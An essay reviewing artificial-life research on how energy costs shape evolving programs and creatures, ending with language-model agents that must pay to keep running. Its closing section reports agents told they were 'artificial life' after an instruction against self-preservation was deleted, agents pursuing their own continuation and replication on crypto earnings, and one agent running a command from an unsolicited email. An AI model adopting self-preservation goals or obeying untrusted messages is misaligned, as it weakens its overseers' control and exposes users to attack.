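An agent in Geb can run whatever neural network its genes build, and it needs no extra energy to run a larger one. Animals do need energy to run their brains. The human brain uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy, according to *Metabolic limits on classical information processing by biological cells* (2021), and neurons use about the same amount however much they are signalling. *Some Computational Aspects of Essential Properties of Evolution and Life* (2012) argues from physics that learning requires an organism to replace old information with new, which always releases some energy into its surroundings.

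So a brain has to benefit the animal enough to make up for the energy it uses. One version of this idea, the Expensive Brain Hypothesis, is that a larger brain can evolve only if the animal takes in more energy or uses less on its other organs. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) tested this hypothesis with simulated foragers.

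Researchers can impose the same condition on programs by making every instruction use energy from the same store that reproduction draws on. Suppose each instruction uses 1 unit, and a mutation adds a 10-instruction routine that runs once per round to search for extra energy. The routine must bring in more than 10 units per round on average to be worth running. If it finds 40 units one time in five, it brings in an average of 8, and selection tends to remove it. If it finds them one time in three, it brings in about 13, and selection tends to keep it. If instructions used no energy, the mutant would be no worse off even if the routine never found anything.

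### Programs on a budget

*Tapes Together Strong*, by Kunal Jha and colleagues, describes a world where running instructions uses energy in this way. The world starts with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80 microprocessor. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had already shown that replicators can arise from random Z80 code when running it uses no energy.

In each epoch, the software gives every program 24 units of energy, pairs it with another program and joins the two into a loop of 64 bytes. Both then run at once, and each can read and overwrite the other. Every instruction uses 1 unit, even an invalid one. A program's chance of running the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so a program with 60 units gets about three of every four turns against a partner with 20. At the end of the epoch, the software cuts the loop in half and returns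 both programs to the population. Each keeps its remaining energy, up to 255 units.

A program reproduces by overwriting its partner with its own code, although it has no built-in command for reproducing. It does have an instruction for stealing energy from its partner, but the program receives only 80 per cent of the energy it takes, and the rest disappears.

Jha and colleagues work out the payoffs for a program that needs 11 instructions to copy itself. If each theft takes 16 units, a program's energy changes as follows over one epoch:

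| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 24 − 11 = 13 | 13 − 16 = −3 |
| Program steals | 13 + 12.8 = 25.8 | 13 + 12.8 − 16 = 9.8 |

The choice to steal is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Stealing brings in 12.8 units whatever the partner does, but if both steal, each ends up with 9.8 units instead of the 13 they could have had if neither stole.

The table understates the energy needed for copying. Its figure of 11 is the length in bytes of an efficient handwritten replicator, but in an execution log that Jha and colleagues print, each byte copied uses 1 unit. Copying all 32 bytes therefore takes at least 32 units, which is more than a program receives in an epoch, so it has to use stored energy. The table also omits the 1 unit that the steal instruction uses. Neither correction changes the dilemma, because stealing still leaves a program with more energy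 whatever its partner does.

### Why theft stayed rare

Stealing settled at a low level in runs of 6 million epochs with random pairing, even though thieves should do well in such a world, especially when programs meet at random and cannot remember earlier partners. This happened at each theft size in the main experiment, and also when programs could set the amount themselves.

Jha and colleagues' explanation is that thieves drain the energy they need for copying, while programs that leave each other's energy alone build up savings that let them run faster in later encounters. In the printed log, a program with 200 units meets a thief with 157. The thief steals 16 units, and the other program overwrites the first two bytes of the thief's code. The thief steals once more and ends up with more energy than its victim. But when it loops back to the start of its code, the damaged bytes send it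 to an instruction that makes it halt. The victim then copies itself over the thief.

The victim here counts as the "cooperator" because Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it does not steal energy while copying itself. They acknowledge that this does not make it harmless. Every successful replicator in this world destroys another program's code. The result therefore shows programs avoiding one wasteful kind of attack, but gives little evidence about whether they help each other.

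Mutation might have kept theft rare by repeatedly breaking the steal instruction. To check this, Jha and colleagues turned mutation off and started with random programs. They added working replicators to 1 per cent of the programs and, independently, the steal instruction to 1 per cent. Thieves still never made up more than a fifth of the population, so mutation cannot be the whole explanation. Thieves also did significantly worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16.

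Jha and colleagues derive a limit that seems to fit this drop. A thief runs out of energy before it finishes copying if

2ε < *L*(1 + (1 − α)δ)

where ε is each program's income, *L* is the number of bytes it must write, α is the efficiency of theft and δ is the amount taken with each write. With the numbers above and thefts of 16, the right side is 11 × 4.2 = 46.2, just below the pair's income of 48. With thefts of 17 it is 48.4, so the thief starves.

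However, the formula allows a thief to take 16 units eleven times from a partner that started with 24, although the simulation's rules stop a program's energy from falling below zero. If a thief can take only what its partner has, it can take at most 24 units. Taking all 24 destroys 4.8 units and leaves the thief with 43.2, more than enough for 11 writes. The formula may therefore overstate how often thieves starve themselves.

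A broader set of experiments also fits the formula poorly. Jha and colleagues made the steal instruction harder for mutation to break, then ran every combination of six theft sizes and four efficiencies ten times. Averaged over the efficiencies, the results were:

| Units taken per theft | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves (per cent of population) | 11.1 | 16.8 | 31.3 | 7.5 | 22.6 | 30.0 |

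Thieves were about as common at 64 units as at 16, where the formula predicts that large thefts will usually fail. Efficiency also made little difference. Thieves made up 21.0 per cent of the population when they kept a quarter of what they took, and 20.4 per cent when they kept 95 per cent. Overall, they averaged about a fifth of the population in these runs.

Jha and colleagues conclude that wasted energy is not enough to explain the result, and they suggest that the timing of reproduction helps explain it. They tested this in a much simpler model, where 1,000 agents meet in random pairs. Two cooperators gain 2 units each, two thieves lose 0.5 each, and a thief that meets a cooperator gains 3.5 while the cooperator loses 2. One agent in each pair then replaces the other's strategy with its own, and each agent's chance of doing so equals its share of the pair's energy.

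Suppose a thief and a cooperator both have 10 units of energy. If the theft comes first, the thief has 13.5 units and the cooperator has 8, and the thief has a 63 per cent chance of replacing the cooperator. If the software picks which one replaces the other before the theft, the thief's chance is 50 per cent. In the simulations, thieves took over under the first rule and cooperators under the second. When the timing could evolve as well, cooperators won unless two thieves gained energy from meeting each other, and even then cooperators kept a substantial share of the population.

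This shows that timing can decide the outcome, but not that it explains the Z80 results. In the Z80 world, stealing immediately raises a thief's chance of running the next instruction, which is closer to the rule under which thieves won.

Theft also did better under some other energy rules. In one supplementary experiment, programs with 128 units or more received no free energy, and whichever partner had more energy always ran first. When each theft took 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population. When the software took the energy for each instruction from the program whose code was being run, even if its partner was running it, sharing energy became common instead of stealing. In a separate experiment with this rule and no stealing, some programs evolved to run copying code in their partner's half of the loop, which used the partner's energy for their own reproduction.

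### Solving problems for energy

Jha and colleagues also used this world to study when programs spend energy on solving problems. They gave each location a fixed number *b* and each program a new random number *x* every epoch. A program could earn energy by computing *x* + *b* alone, or by adding *x* to its partner's number, which took more instructions to read. Programs received free energy only when their reserves fell below a threshold.

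The higher the threshold, the fewer problems the programs solved. This is good evidence that a need for energy can favour computation, at least when programs earn the energy by computing. The problems only involved addition, though, and a reward is obviously worth less to a program that gets energy anyway.

When both kinds of problem were available, the rewards formed another dilemma. Two programs that both solved the joint problem got 144 units each, and two that both worked alone got 120 each. If one worked on the joint problem and the other worked alone, the solo worker got 168 and the other got 48. Populations with very little free energy still came to favour the joint problem. But when programs had to evolve their own way of passing their numbers to each other, joint solutions became much rarer.

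Joint solutions were more common when programs interacted only with their neighbours on a grid. Local interaction helped even more when some places received more energy than others. Replicators appeared first in the energy-rich areas and later spread into poorer ones. When programs were paired at random instead, populations stayed simple and had little energy.

Even with a uniform supply, local populations scored higher on higher-order entropy, the paper's measure of complexity. It measures how much structure a compression program can find in the population beyond the frequencies of individual bytes. The score also rises when the population fills with copies of one program. Programs in local populations were more alike, so the higher scores may partly reflect this similarity rather than complexity.

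None of these experiments includes a control in which energy is unlimited or instructions use none, so they don't show how evolution would have gone if energy hadn't limited computing. Jha and colleagues tried energy incomes from 12 to 64 units in preliminary runs. They chose 24 because programs starved before they could copy themselves if the income was too low, and had no need for social behaviour if it was too high.

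### The missing control

A related study from Google does include runs in which computing is free. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with 524,288 random Z80 programs divided among 32 niches, each with its own polynomial to calculate, such as *n*² + *n*. The software tested each program before deciding whether it could interact with a partner, which it had to do to reproduce. A program that failed the test had a 30 per cent chance of interacting. For one that passed, the chance was

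1 − *C* × (steps used / 512)

where *C* sets the cost of computing and 512 is the most steps a program can run. At *C* = 0, every program that passes can interact. At *C* = 0.7, a correct program that halts after 50 steps has a 93 per cent chance, while one that uses all 512 has a 30 per cent chance, the same as if it had failed.

Cicala and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each of eight energy costs for computing, from 0 to 0.7. Raising the cost did not change how often solutions evolved, but it made programs run for fewer steps, mainly because they evolved to halt once they had the answer.

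Halting early is useful in the test, but a program that halts before copying itself can't reproduce. In a few runs, some programs evolved to check a register, a small storage slot in the processor, and halt only if it wasn't zero. The register held the input during the test and zero during interactions. This behaviour became more common as the energy needed for computing increased, so an energy requirement can sometimes favour an extra decision if the decision saves enough steps.

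Cicala and colleagues penalized programs only for the steps they ran during the test, and programs could not save energy or starve. Their result is still the best evidence in this report on the effect of penalizing computation, because they varied the penalty from zero and kept everything else the same. The penalty made programs more efficient, but they solved problems just as well without it.

Limited memory affected problem-solving more. The first replicators to take over used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later replicators used the Z80's block-copy instruction, which needs only a few bytes, leaving room for code that solved problems. When Cicala and colleagues removed the tests, the later replicators still took over, but more slowly. So even if running code uses no energy, a long routine may have to be useful enough to justify the space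 it takes from other code.

### Selection for quieter controllers

*Information-driven evolution in energy-constrained cellular automata* (2026) describes a world where the energy an organism uses depends on how varied its internal activity is. Each cell of a two-dimensional grid contains an agent whose small controller decides how the cell changes. Agents consume local resources that grow back. They survive and reproduce if they balance their energy and keep their internal condition stable, and no outside formula scores them.

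The energy cost is proportional to the Shannon entropy of the controller's internal states:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the fraction of time the controller spends in state *i*. A controller that never leaves one state has an entropy of zero. One that spends equal time in four states has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that spends 97 per cent of its time in one state and 1 per cent in each of the others has about 0.24 bits. If each bit costs half a unit per step, these three controllers pay 0, 1 and 0.12 units.

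Over long simulations, selection disfavoured processing that used more energy. Controllers evolved towards low entropy and stable behaviour, and cells with more varied internal activity died sooner. Cells' tolerance of changes in their internal condition became one of the main limits on survival. Resource use and regrowth produced lasting spatial patterns.

The fall in entropy is roughly what one would expect from a rule that makes entropy use up energy, and it doesn't show that the controllers became less capable. A controller that switches among four states at random has the highest possible entropy for its size and may do nothing useful, while one that waits in a single state and reacts only to rare dangers has very low entropy. The model is evidence that an energy penalty can remove variable activity that uses more energy than it brings in, but we can't tell from entropy alone whether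 a controller is efficient or hardly does anything.

### Pruning too much

The foraging experiments by Heesom-Green and colleagues show more directly how a penalty affects the size of a controller. Their agents searched a grid for edible food and tried to avoid poison, recognisable by its colour. In some worlds the colours changed with the seasons, with up to four seasons per episode. When there was no penalty for network size, networks grew in every world and did not differ significantly in size between worlds. When the penalty rose with size, networks still grew modestly in worlds with one to three seasons. With four seasons, they showed no lasting growth and ended up smaller than with one or two.

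Heesom-Green and colleagues attribute this to agents eating less in the most seasonal world, which left them less energy to support a large network. But their agents could not starve. The simulation only subtracted the energy a network used from the score that determined which agents reproduced. Doubling the original network used one extra unit per episode, the value of one piece of food. Whether an agent found five pieces or ten, the larger network was worthwhile only if it brought in more than one extra piece. A better explanation for these runs is that extra neurons brought in less additional food when the seasons kept changing.

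Energy use can therefore keep networks small in a world where larger ones would eventually be useful. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment in which larger networks always used more energy, but some populations evolved in a constant world before facing seasons. Their networks shrank after the change but stayed larger than those of populations that had lived with seasons from the start. When the seasonal changes were unpredictable, the populations that began in a constant world also collected more food. Populations that started in the unpredictable world never evolved networks that large, perhaps because the first small additions didn't bring in enough food to make up for the energy they used. However, the measure of food collected leaves out the energy the larger networks used, so the agents may have gained less overall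 than it suggests.

How a designer imposes the cost also matters. In the Genesis platform, the software rejects any offspring whose metabolic cost is above a threshold, but selection does not favour lower metabolic costs below it. Sharma (2026) reports in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* that in an early version, evolution continued in 7 of 12 runs after a fitness score was removed, but behavioural complexity levelled off in all seven. A later version used a different genetic encoding and let the environments evolve along with the agents. In one run, controllers grew from about 52 nodes to 467. When Sharma limited them to 52, their behaviour stopped becoming more varied after 1,200 generations.

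Sharma could remove up to 80 per cent of the larger network's connections without hurting its performance. She takes this as a sign that its abilities were spread across the network, but many of the connections may have been unnecessary. Under a threshold, removing unnecessary connections brings no advantage as long as the total stays below the limit, whereas if each connection used energy, selection would favour any mutation that removed a useless one.

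## Worlds where creatures with neural networks must feed themselves

Researchers have built simulated worlds of scattered food and filled them with creatures that have neural networks for brains, to see what evolves when a brain uses energy and has to help its owner find more. The creatures sense their surroundings, move, eat, use up energy, breed and die. In the purest versions, no formula rewards them for particular behaviors.

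### PolyWorld

Yaeger's PolyWorld, from the early 1990s, became the model for later worlds of this kind. Its creatures see a strip of coloured pixels and sense their own energy level. Their genes determine the structure of their neural networks, and the connections then change with experience. Each network controls seven actions: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, adjusting the field of view, and brightening the front of the body.

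PolyWorld sometimes used a formula to score its creatures on things like eating, mating and moving. Until a population could sustain itself by mating, the software could breed replacements from the highest scorers. According to *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011), the scores could also matter later, because when the world was full, the lowest-scoring creature died to make room for each newborn.

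Simple behaviour was often enough to survive. One population ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and bumped into food and partners often enough to live. Another ran laps around the edge of the world and ate runners that had died along the way. Yaeger later saw creatures that slowed down at food, fled from attackers or fought back. In a single simulation, some also circled food and followed one another. He never saw circling or following in creatures with an older, simpler network design, although they also had to eat.

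Yaeger's paper also reports that populations like the indolent cannibals still evolved when he stopped dead bodies from turning into food. The cannibals had seemed to live on the free energy in their newborns, but Yaeger concluded that the main benefit of staying in one place was having mates nearby.

Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, tested whether the struggle to survive makes the brains of PolyWorld's creatures more complex. They stopped using the scoring formula and limited the population by making every activity use more energy as the world filled up. They ran ten simulations and paired each with a neutral shadow run, in which the creatures that reproduced and died were picked at random. Their measure of complexity is high when parts of a network both specialise and work together.

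For about the first 4,000 time steps, complexity rose faster with natural selection than without it. The starting creatures could not sustain their numbers, so selection favoured improvements. Complexity then levelled off in the populations under natural selection, and by about step 7,000 the randomly bred populations had overtaken them. Yaeger and colleagues explain that selection had produced a "good enough" solution and was now removing most changes to it. Seven of the ten populations stayed near that level until the runs ended at step 30,000, after roughly 400 generations. In the other three, complexity jumped a second time late in the runs.

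So the need to eat first increased the creatures' complexity and then helped maintain it. But higher complexity would not necessarily have meant more intelligence. When the researchers bred creatures directly for complexity, their complexity scores roughly tripled, but the creatures just spun around.

### A much larger world

PolyWorld's larger simulations had about 300 creatures. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes worlds with more than 60,000. The largest grid was 1,024 by 1,024 cells, and most runs lasted 2 million time steps or until the population died out.

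Agents in these worlds need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses a little water, which returns to the ground and flows downhill, and a little energy, which disappears. Their bodies are made of biomass. Each agent must contain a fixed amount, so it has to collect extra before it can reproduce. The total amounts of water and biomass never change, but new energy slowly grows on biomass lying in the open.

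An agent that runs out of something it needs loses health quickly and dies, leaving whatever it was carrying in that cell. Agents also weaken with age. Each agent has a small neural network, usually with between 10,000 and 25,000 adjustable numbers. The first networks are random, and each child gets a copy of its parent's network with small random changes. Agents don't learn during their lives, so behaviour can improve only through mutation and selection.

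### From thirst to foraging

The best-studied map is a beach, part sea and part dry land. In a typical run on a 256 by 256 grid, every agent that started on land died of thirst within 5,000 steps. Those in the sea multiplied, but some wandered ashore, couldn't find their way back and died there.

These deaths gradually moved the population's building material onto land. By step 50,000 the loose biomass there had nearly doubled, and the sea could no longer support as many agents. By step 125,000 almost all the biomass was on land and the population had nearly died out. The last agent died around step 185,000, although plenty of food remained.

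In other runs, the agents had a compass that showed which of four directions they were facing. A typical run began the same way, but some agents used the compass to stay in the relative safety of the corners. Around step 150,000, some began going inland to eat and returning to the sea to drink. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach of loose biomass, and the population survived to the end of the run.

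An agent can make these trips without a map or a memory. Suppose it sets out with 40 units of water and uses one per step. It can walk inland until it has 20 left, then turn around and walk back. The network can sense the water level, which indicates how far the agent has gone. With a compass, a rule like "go inland when full and seaward when half empty" would be enough. Bejjani and colleagues did not analyse the networks to see whether they used this rule.

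The researchers counted a population as foraging inland, which they call "mining", if the loose biomass on land fell by at least 10 per cent from its peak. They ran the beach four times at each size with a compass and four times without:

| Grid width | Starting agents | Foraged inland, with compass | Died out, with compass | Foraged inland, no compass | Died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
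| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Agents in larger worlds foraged more reliably but did not clear more of the land. The first fall in biomass averaged 82 per cent in the smallest worlds where agents foraged and 14 per cent in the largest. A limit on how far agents could travel from the sea would roughly explain this, since a larger beach extends further inland.

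Four runs per size is a small sample, so Bejjani and colleagues did 192 more, half with a compass, on grids 128 and 512 cells wide. They then estimated how world size and the compass each changed the rate of extinction and the rate at which foraging began:

| Change | Extinction rate multiplied by | Foraging rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 512 instead of 128 | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.07) | 6.1 (3.6 to 10.2) |
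| Compass instead of none | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | 34.6 (13.5 to 88.6) |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. An extinction rate of 0.04 means that if 5 per cent of the surviving small worlds died out over a short period, only about 0.2 per cent of comparable large ones would. Both changes helped a great deal, but the compass had a much larger effect on foraging than world size did.

The shape of the land also mattered. On four other maps at the 512 size, agents with a compass foraged in all four runs on an island, all four on an isthmus, three of four beside a channel, and two of four around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the island and the isthmus are easier because walking straight east or west always leads to water. Around a lake, the right direction depends on where the agent is. Even without a compass, agents foraged in three of the four island runs.

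### Why size helps

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether foraging is more reliable in larger worlds only because random fluctuations average out in a larger population. They kept the total area, starting resources and starting number of agents the same but divided them among 4 worlds of width 512, 16 of width 256 or 64 of width 128. With a compass, agents foraged inland in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones. In the smallest worlds, foraging was unreliable and many populations died out. The researchers argue that the success rates should have been about equal if size only averaged out chance.

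This leaves a simple explanation open. Suppose an area the size of the smallest world has a 30 per cent chance of producing a successful forager. If 16 such areas had independent chances, the probability that at least one of them succeeded would be

1 − 0.7¹⁶ ≈ 99.7 per cent

In one large world, the successful forager's descendants can spread to other areas, and survivors can resettle places where everyone has died. Neither can happen between separate small worlds. The control therefore shows that one connected population does better than several isolated ones with the same total resources, but not that a larger world leads to more advanced behaviour.

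The other experiments fit this explanation. On the 256 grid, populations that started with 128 agents foraged as often as those that started with 8,192, because they all soon grew or shrank to a similar size. The outcome depends on how many agents the world can support over time. Populations with the smallest networks always died out on the 256 grid but foraged consistently on the 512 grid, where more agents were trying out mutations.

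More food helped for the same reason. When Bejjani and colleagues raised the share of cells that started with biomass from one in 16 to one in two, the average peak population rose from 1,608 to 5,353. Foraging became more reliable, and extinction became rarer. Faster energy growth had a similar effect, and foraging appeared consistently once the growth rate reached about 3 per cent of its standard setting. Within the range they tested, scarcity mostly killed populations before they could discover how to forage. This is compatible with the peak in diversity at intermediate supply in Avida, because Bejjani and colleagues tracked one behaviour and did not count species.

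### Sight and predation

Better senses also helped in an all-water world where agents could attack one another. On the 512 grid, populations of agents that could see a seven-by-seven square of cells around them averaged about 16,300, compared with 7,300 for agents without sight. The sighted agents spent 53 per cent of their actions eating, compared with 40 per cent for the others, and moved much less.

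The sighted agents attacked about a third as often as the blind agents but killed about twice as many agents per attack. Bejjani and colleagues see this as a sign of specialised predation, but they warn that the blind agents' kill rates are hard to interpret because blind agents sometimes crowded together, and one attack can kill every agent in a three-by-three square.

Agents with a nine-by-nine view did about as well as those with a seven-by-seven view. The researchers think this is because the agents have no memory, so something at the edge of their vision rarely changes what they should do next.

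### Hunger in every run

Bejjani and colleagues also varied mutation rates, network sizes, attack strength and health, but agents had to eat in every version. The results therefore show what can evolve among agents that must eat and how sensors and space affect it, but not whether it could have evolved without that need.

An experiment could test this by keeping the journey inland but removing the danger of starving. For example, agents could use no energy or water but reproduce only after carrying a token from inland back to the sea. If they learned the route as reliably as hungry agents, that would show that this kind of navigation can evolve from a requirement on reproduction alone. Making food and water unnecessary without adding such a requirement would not settle the question, because the agents would have no reason to go inland.

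The behaviours are also simple. Going inland and back is an achievement for a population that started with random networks, but the agents have no memory, so they can't recall where they last found food or plan a route from past experience.

### JaxLife: programmable robots

In *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), agents also eat to survive, and the energy they use for an action depends on the terrain they are on. Their networks have a memory, but the connections don't change during an agent's life. Agents can send messages and alter the terrain, including how much food it produces.

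The world also contains robots, which can do the same things as agents but don't eat or reproduce. An agent programs a robot by sending it a message. Robots use no energy and act several times for each turn an agent gets, so a well-programmed one could be very useful. To show what was possible, Lu and colleagues wrote programs by hand that made robots patrol, carry agents around and make large areas more fertile. The researchers also proved that a row of robots could carry out any computation, given unlimited space.

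In a run of about 65,000 steps with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents began travelling along a diagonal strip of land. Robots moved along the same strip and helped make it more fertile. The population's energy use rose sharply, then fell after the strip collapsed. With 256 agents, the swings were larger because the agents exhausted their main source of food. With too few agents, no large patterns formed.

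Lu and colleagues describe the evolved behaviors as rudimentary agriculture, tool use and communication. The evidence is strongest for agriculture, because the land changed in a structured way while the robots were raising its output. But there were no comparison runs without robots, so it is unclear how much the robots contributed.

The evidence for communication is weaker. The researchers measured how much an agent's actions would change if the messages it received changed slightly. This sensitivity rose over time in most settings but stayed close to zero with 256 agents. Even where it rose, the agents may have been reacting to messages that contained no useful information.

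The evolved robots resembled one of the simpler handwritten designs, which moves in one direction and fertilises the ground. Lu and colleagues do not report any evolved robots that carried agents or performed calculations. They found that results varied greatly with the starting conditions.

Farming can also emerge when a designer rewards agents directly. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), agents on a 30 by 30 grid receive rewards for harvesting certain plants, minus a fixed penalty for each harvest. Because the designer chose these rewards, the resulting agriculture is not evidence of what hunger alone can produce.

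### Are these worlds too thin?

Lu and colleagues built JaxLife because they thought earlier worlds were not expressive enough. Agents in those worlds could not reasonably be expected to discuss mathematics or build an advanced machine, however long they evolved. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) makes a similar criticism of PolyWorld, whose creatures can interact only through a small set of built-in actions.

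*Artificial Life, Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, applies this criticism to the whole field: "Artificial life had evolution, but not enough world." According to the essay, selection worked very well in these simulations and kept producing clever moves, but the worlds soon offered nothing new. On this view, hunger pushes creatures to improve, but the richness of their world limits how far they can go. PolyWorld's early plateau fits this view well.

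The essay also argues that the organisms are too simple. In Bejjani and colleagues' world, a mutation only makes small changes to the numbers in a neural network. In a living thing, a gene acts through cells, tissues and a developing body, so a small mutation can change the whole body in a coordinated way. Even the smallest synthetic cell had 473 genes, and the researchers who made it did not know what 149 of them did.

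JaxLife weakens the simplest version of this argument, because its robots could in principle compute anything, yet the agents mostly used them to produce food. A world must also reward the steps that lead towards a complex ability, as the EQU experiments in Avida showed. JaxLife's agents had no obvious reason to make a robot do arithmetic. The JaxLife runs were also short, so more might have evolved in longer ones.

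Bejjani and colleagues changed the creatures' sensors and space, and the outcomes changed greatly, which is good evidence that both matter. But hunger was present in every run, so the experiments can't show that the richness and size of a world matter more than hunger, which may still be necessary.

### Hahm's recipe for general intelligence

Hahm (2022), in *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species*, argues that a world for evolving general intelligence needs both richness and hunger. The main design principles are:

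- Everything consists of a fixed stock of virtual atoms. A light sensor might require two red and two green atoms, which a parent must eat before it can have a child with that sensor.
- The world is enclosed, and its resources are limited but renewable. On an endless plain, organisms could keep moving to fresh food and would never have to compete.
- The body tells the mind what it needs. When energy runs low, for instance, the agent both senses this and gets the goal of eating.
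- Conditions are neither so gentle that nothing needs to improve nor so harsh that everything dies. As in Taylor's account of drive, the lasting pressure comes from rivals that are also evolving.

Bejjani and colleagues' world follows much of this recipe, but its agents start with no desire to eat or reproduce. Each agent's network receives readings of its internal stores, and selection favours agents that respond usefully to those readings. So foraging, at least, can evolve without the built-in motives that Hahm recommends.

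Competition may not be enough to prevent a plateau either. PolyWorld's creatures could kill and eat one another, but most populations in the paired experiment still settled on a "good enough" solution. However, those runs lasted only about 400 generations, and the creatures had few ways to outdo one another.

Hahm argues that an agent without hunger would use up its energy and die before it could reproduce. That is true if the world has an energy budget, but it doesn't show that the world needs one. Hahm also adopts the AI researcher Wang's definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under that definition, limited resources are part of what intelligence means, so Hahm could not have discovered the link between the two by running simulations.

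### The 2026 worlds

Several newer simulators keep the basic PolyWorld design. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation of Neural A-life* (2026), agents eat grass and use energy to exist, think and act. But every agent's network has the same structure and 300 adjustable numbers, so the energy needed for thinking can't lead agents to evolve smaller brains.

*Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) describes a grid of 100 by 100 locations where each organism has its own energy, hunger and neural network. The energy an organism needs to stay alive remains at a basic rate while the population is below 800, but is about 86 times as high at 2,000. An organism could therefore starve because the population has grown, even if it finds as much food as before. The later version of PolyWorld also used energy to limit the population, which makes it harder to separate the effects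 of hunger from those of crowding.

In *Microcosmos*, Tensen, Regan and colleagues (2026) focus on making the world physically richer. They argue that artificial life lacks realistic physics and the ability to run at scale. Their creatures are flexible threads that swim through a simulated fluid, which limits the movements that work. In very thick fluid, a stroke that looks the same played forwards and backwards produces no net movement, so a swimmer needs a less symmetrical stroke.

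Microcosmos does not yet have a self-sustaining population. Patches of energy in the fluid give the creatures a target to swim towards, but search programs select the swimmers from outside the simulation. Tensen and colleagues found a wide range of swimming styles this way. Computing time grew only in proportion to the number of particles, which should make much larger populations practical.

John (2026) reports in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* that Bejjani's colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute are also planning larger worlds, spread across several processors. Aaron Walsman, who leads the project, hopes to see behaviour like an octopus's or a bird's. He does not know whether that would take an enormous world or a small, well-designed one.

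## Language-model agents that must pay to keep running

Bejjani and colleagues' foragers started with random networks, so all their abilities evolved while they already needed food and water. Several recent projects instead start with a large language model, a program trained to continue text written mostly by people, and use it to run an agent. The model receives a description of the agent's situation and generates the agent's next action, which other software carries out. Such an agent can plan, converse and write programs before anyone gives it a budget of money, computing time or simulated food.

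In PolyWorld, creatures that starve leave no offspring, so starvation changes the next generation's brains. In most of the language-model projects, the model stays the same when an agent runs out of money. The budget influences what agents do mainly because the software includes the balance in the text the model reads. Suppose two agents each have $10 and spend $1 a day, but the software shows only one of them its balance. At that rate both stop after ten days, but only the agent that sees its balance has a reason to save or look for income.

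The simplest designs consist of little more than an account balance and a rule for when to stop. The cryptocurrency publication Bankless describes the Automaton, an open-source agent that spends less when its wallet runs low and stops when the wallet is empty. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent that cannot choose whether to pay, because a blockchain program deducts a fee from its account in every cycle and rejects the cycle if the balance is too low.

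### OpenLife

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put six agents on the open internet and reported on roughly their first twelve weeks, up to mid-June. The agents used several models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT. A language model keeps no memory between sessions, so the researchers surrounded it with other programs. One wakes the agent at intervals. Others turn messages and wallet balances into text, store memories as a network of linked statements, suggest possible actions and build missing tools. The agent also keeps files about who it is and how it should behave. The model reads these files at each waking, so the agent writes some of its own instructions.

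The budget plays the part of metabolism. Every call to the model costs money, and the researchers count an agent as dead when its balance runs out. Early on, the software woke the first agent every five minutes. The agent woke dozens of times a night only to go back to sleep, and at a few cents each, these wake-ups used most of its daily budget. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to the next self to wake up.

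At first the agents had a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep running. From 9 May the researchers kept them alive with a basic income of $15 a day. The agent sami made the first sale in June. It had collected 20 of its essays into a book, and a stranger bought a copy for $5 six days after sami put it on sale.

The agents did respond to difficulties. They saved, waited and changed strategy when mass posting attracted little interest. One of them, liv, accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents later began recording how much to trust each contact. Much of what they made had no obvious connection to survival, including more than a thousand pieces of music that uro composed.

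Masumori and colleagues describe the result as only "partial resource coupling". An agent's actions affected how fast it spent money, and it could in principle earn more, but almost all of its income came from the researchers. People also opened accounts for the agents and repaired failures. The researchers attribute the lack of earned income partly to their own software and partly to websites that require phone numbers and proof of being human. They also observe that a model can be good at solving problems it is given but much worse at finding problems whose solutions would keep it running.

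The agents began to act more on their own initiative, but the budget may have contributed little to this. In late April the researchers deleted an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and began telling the agents they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Self-initiated activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of this new wording from the agents' own tendencies. When the basic income later removed most of the danger of exhausting the budget, total activity fell, but the self-initiated share stayed high. The researchers were also changing other parts of the system, so this only weakly suggests that the agents' initiative did not depend on the threat of death.

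### Earning a living in real markets

Spore.fun, launched in December 2024, came closer to making agents live on what they earned. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed the project for four months. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on social media and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If its token's market value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings, such as how often to post. If the token didn't reach that value in time, for example within 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself.

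The original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still alive. Its token had a total value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

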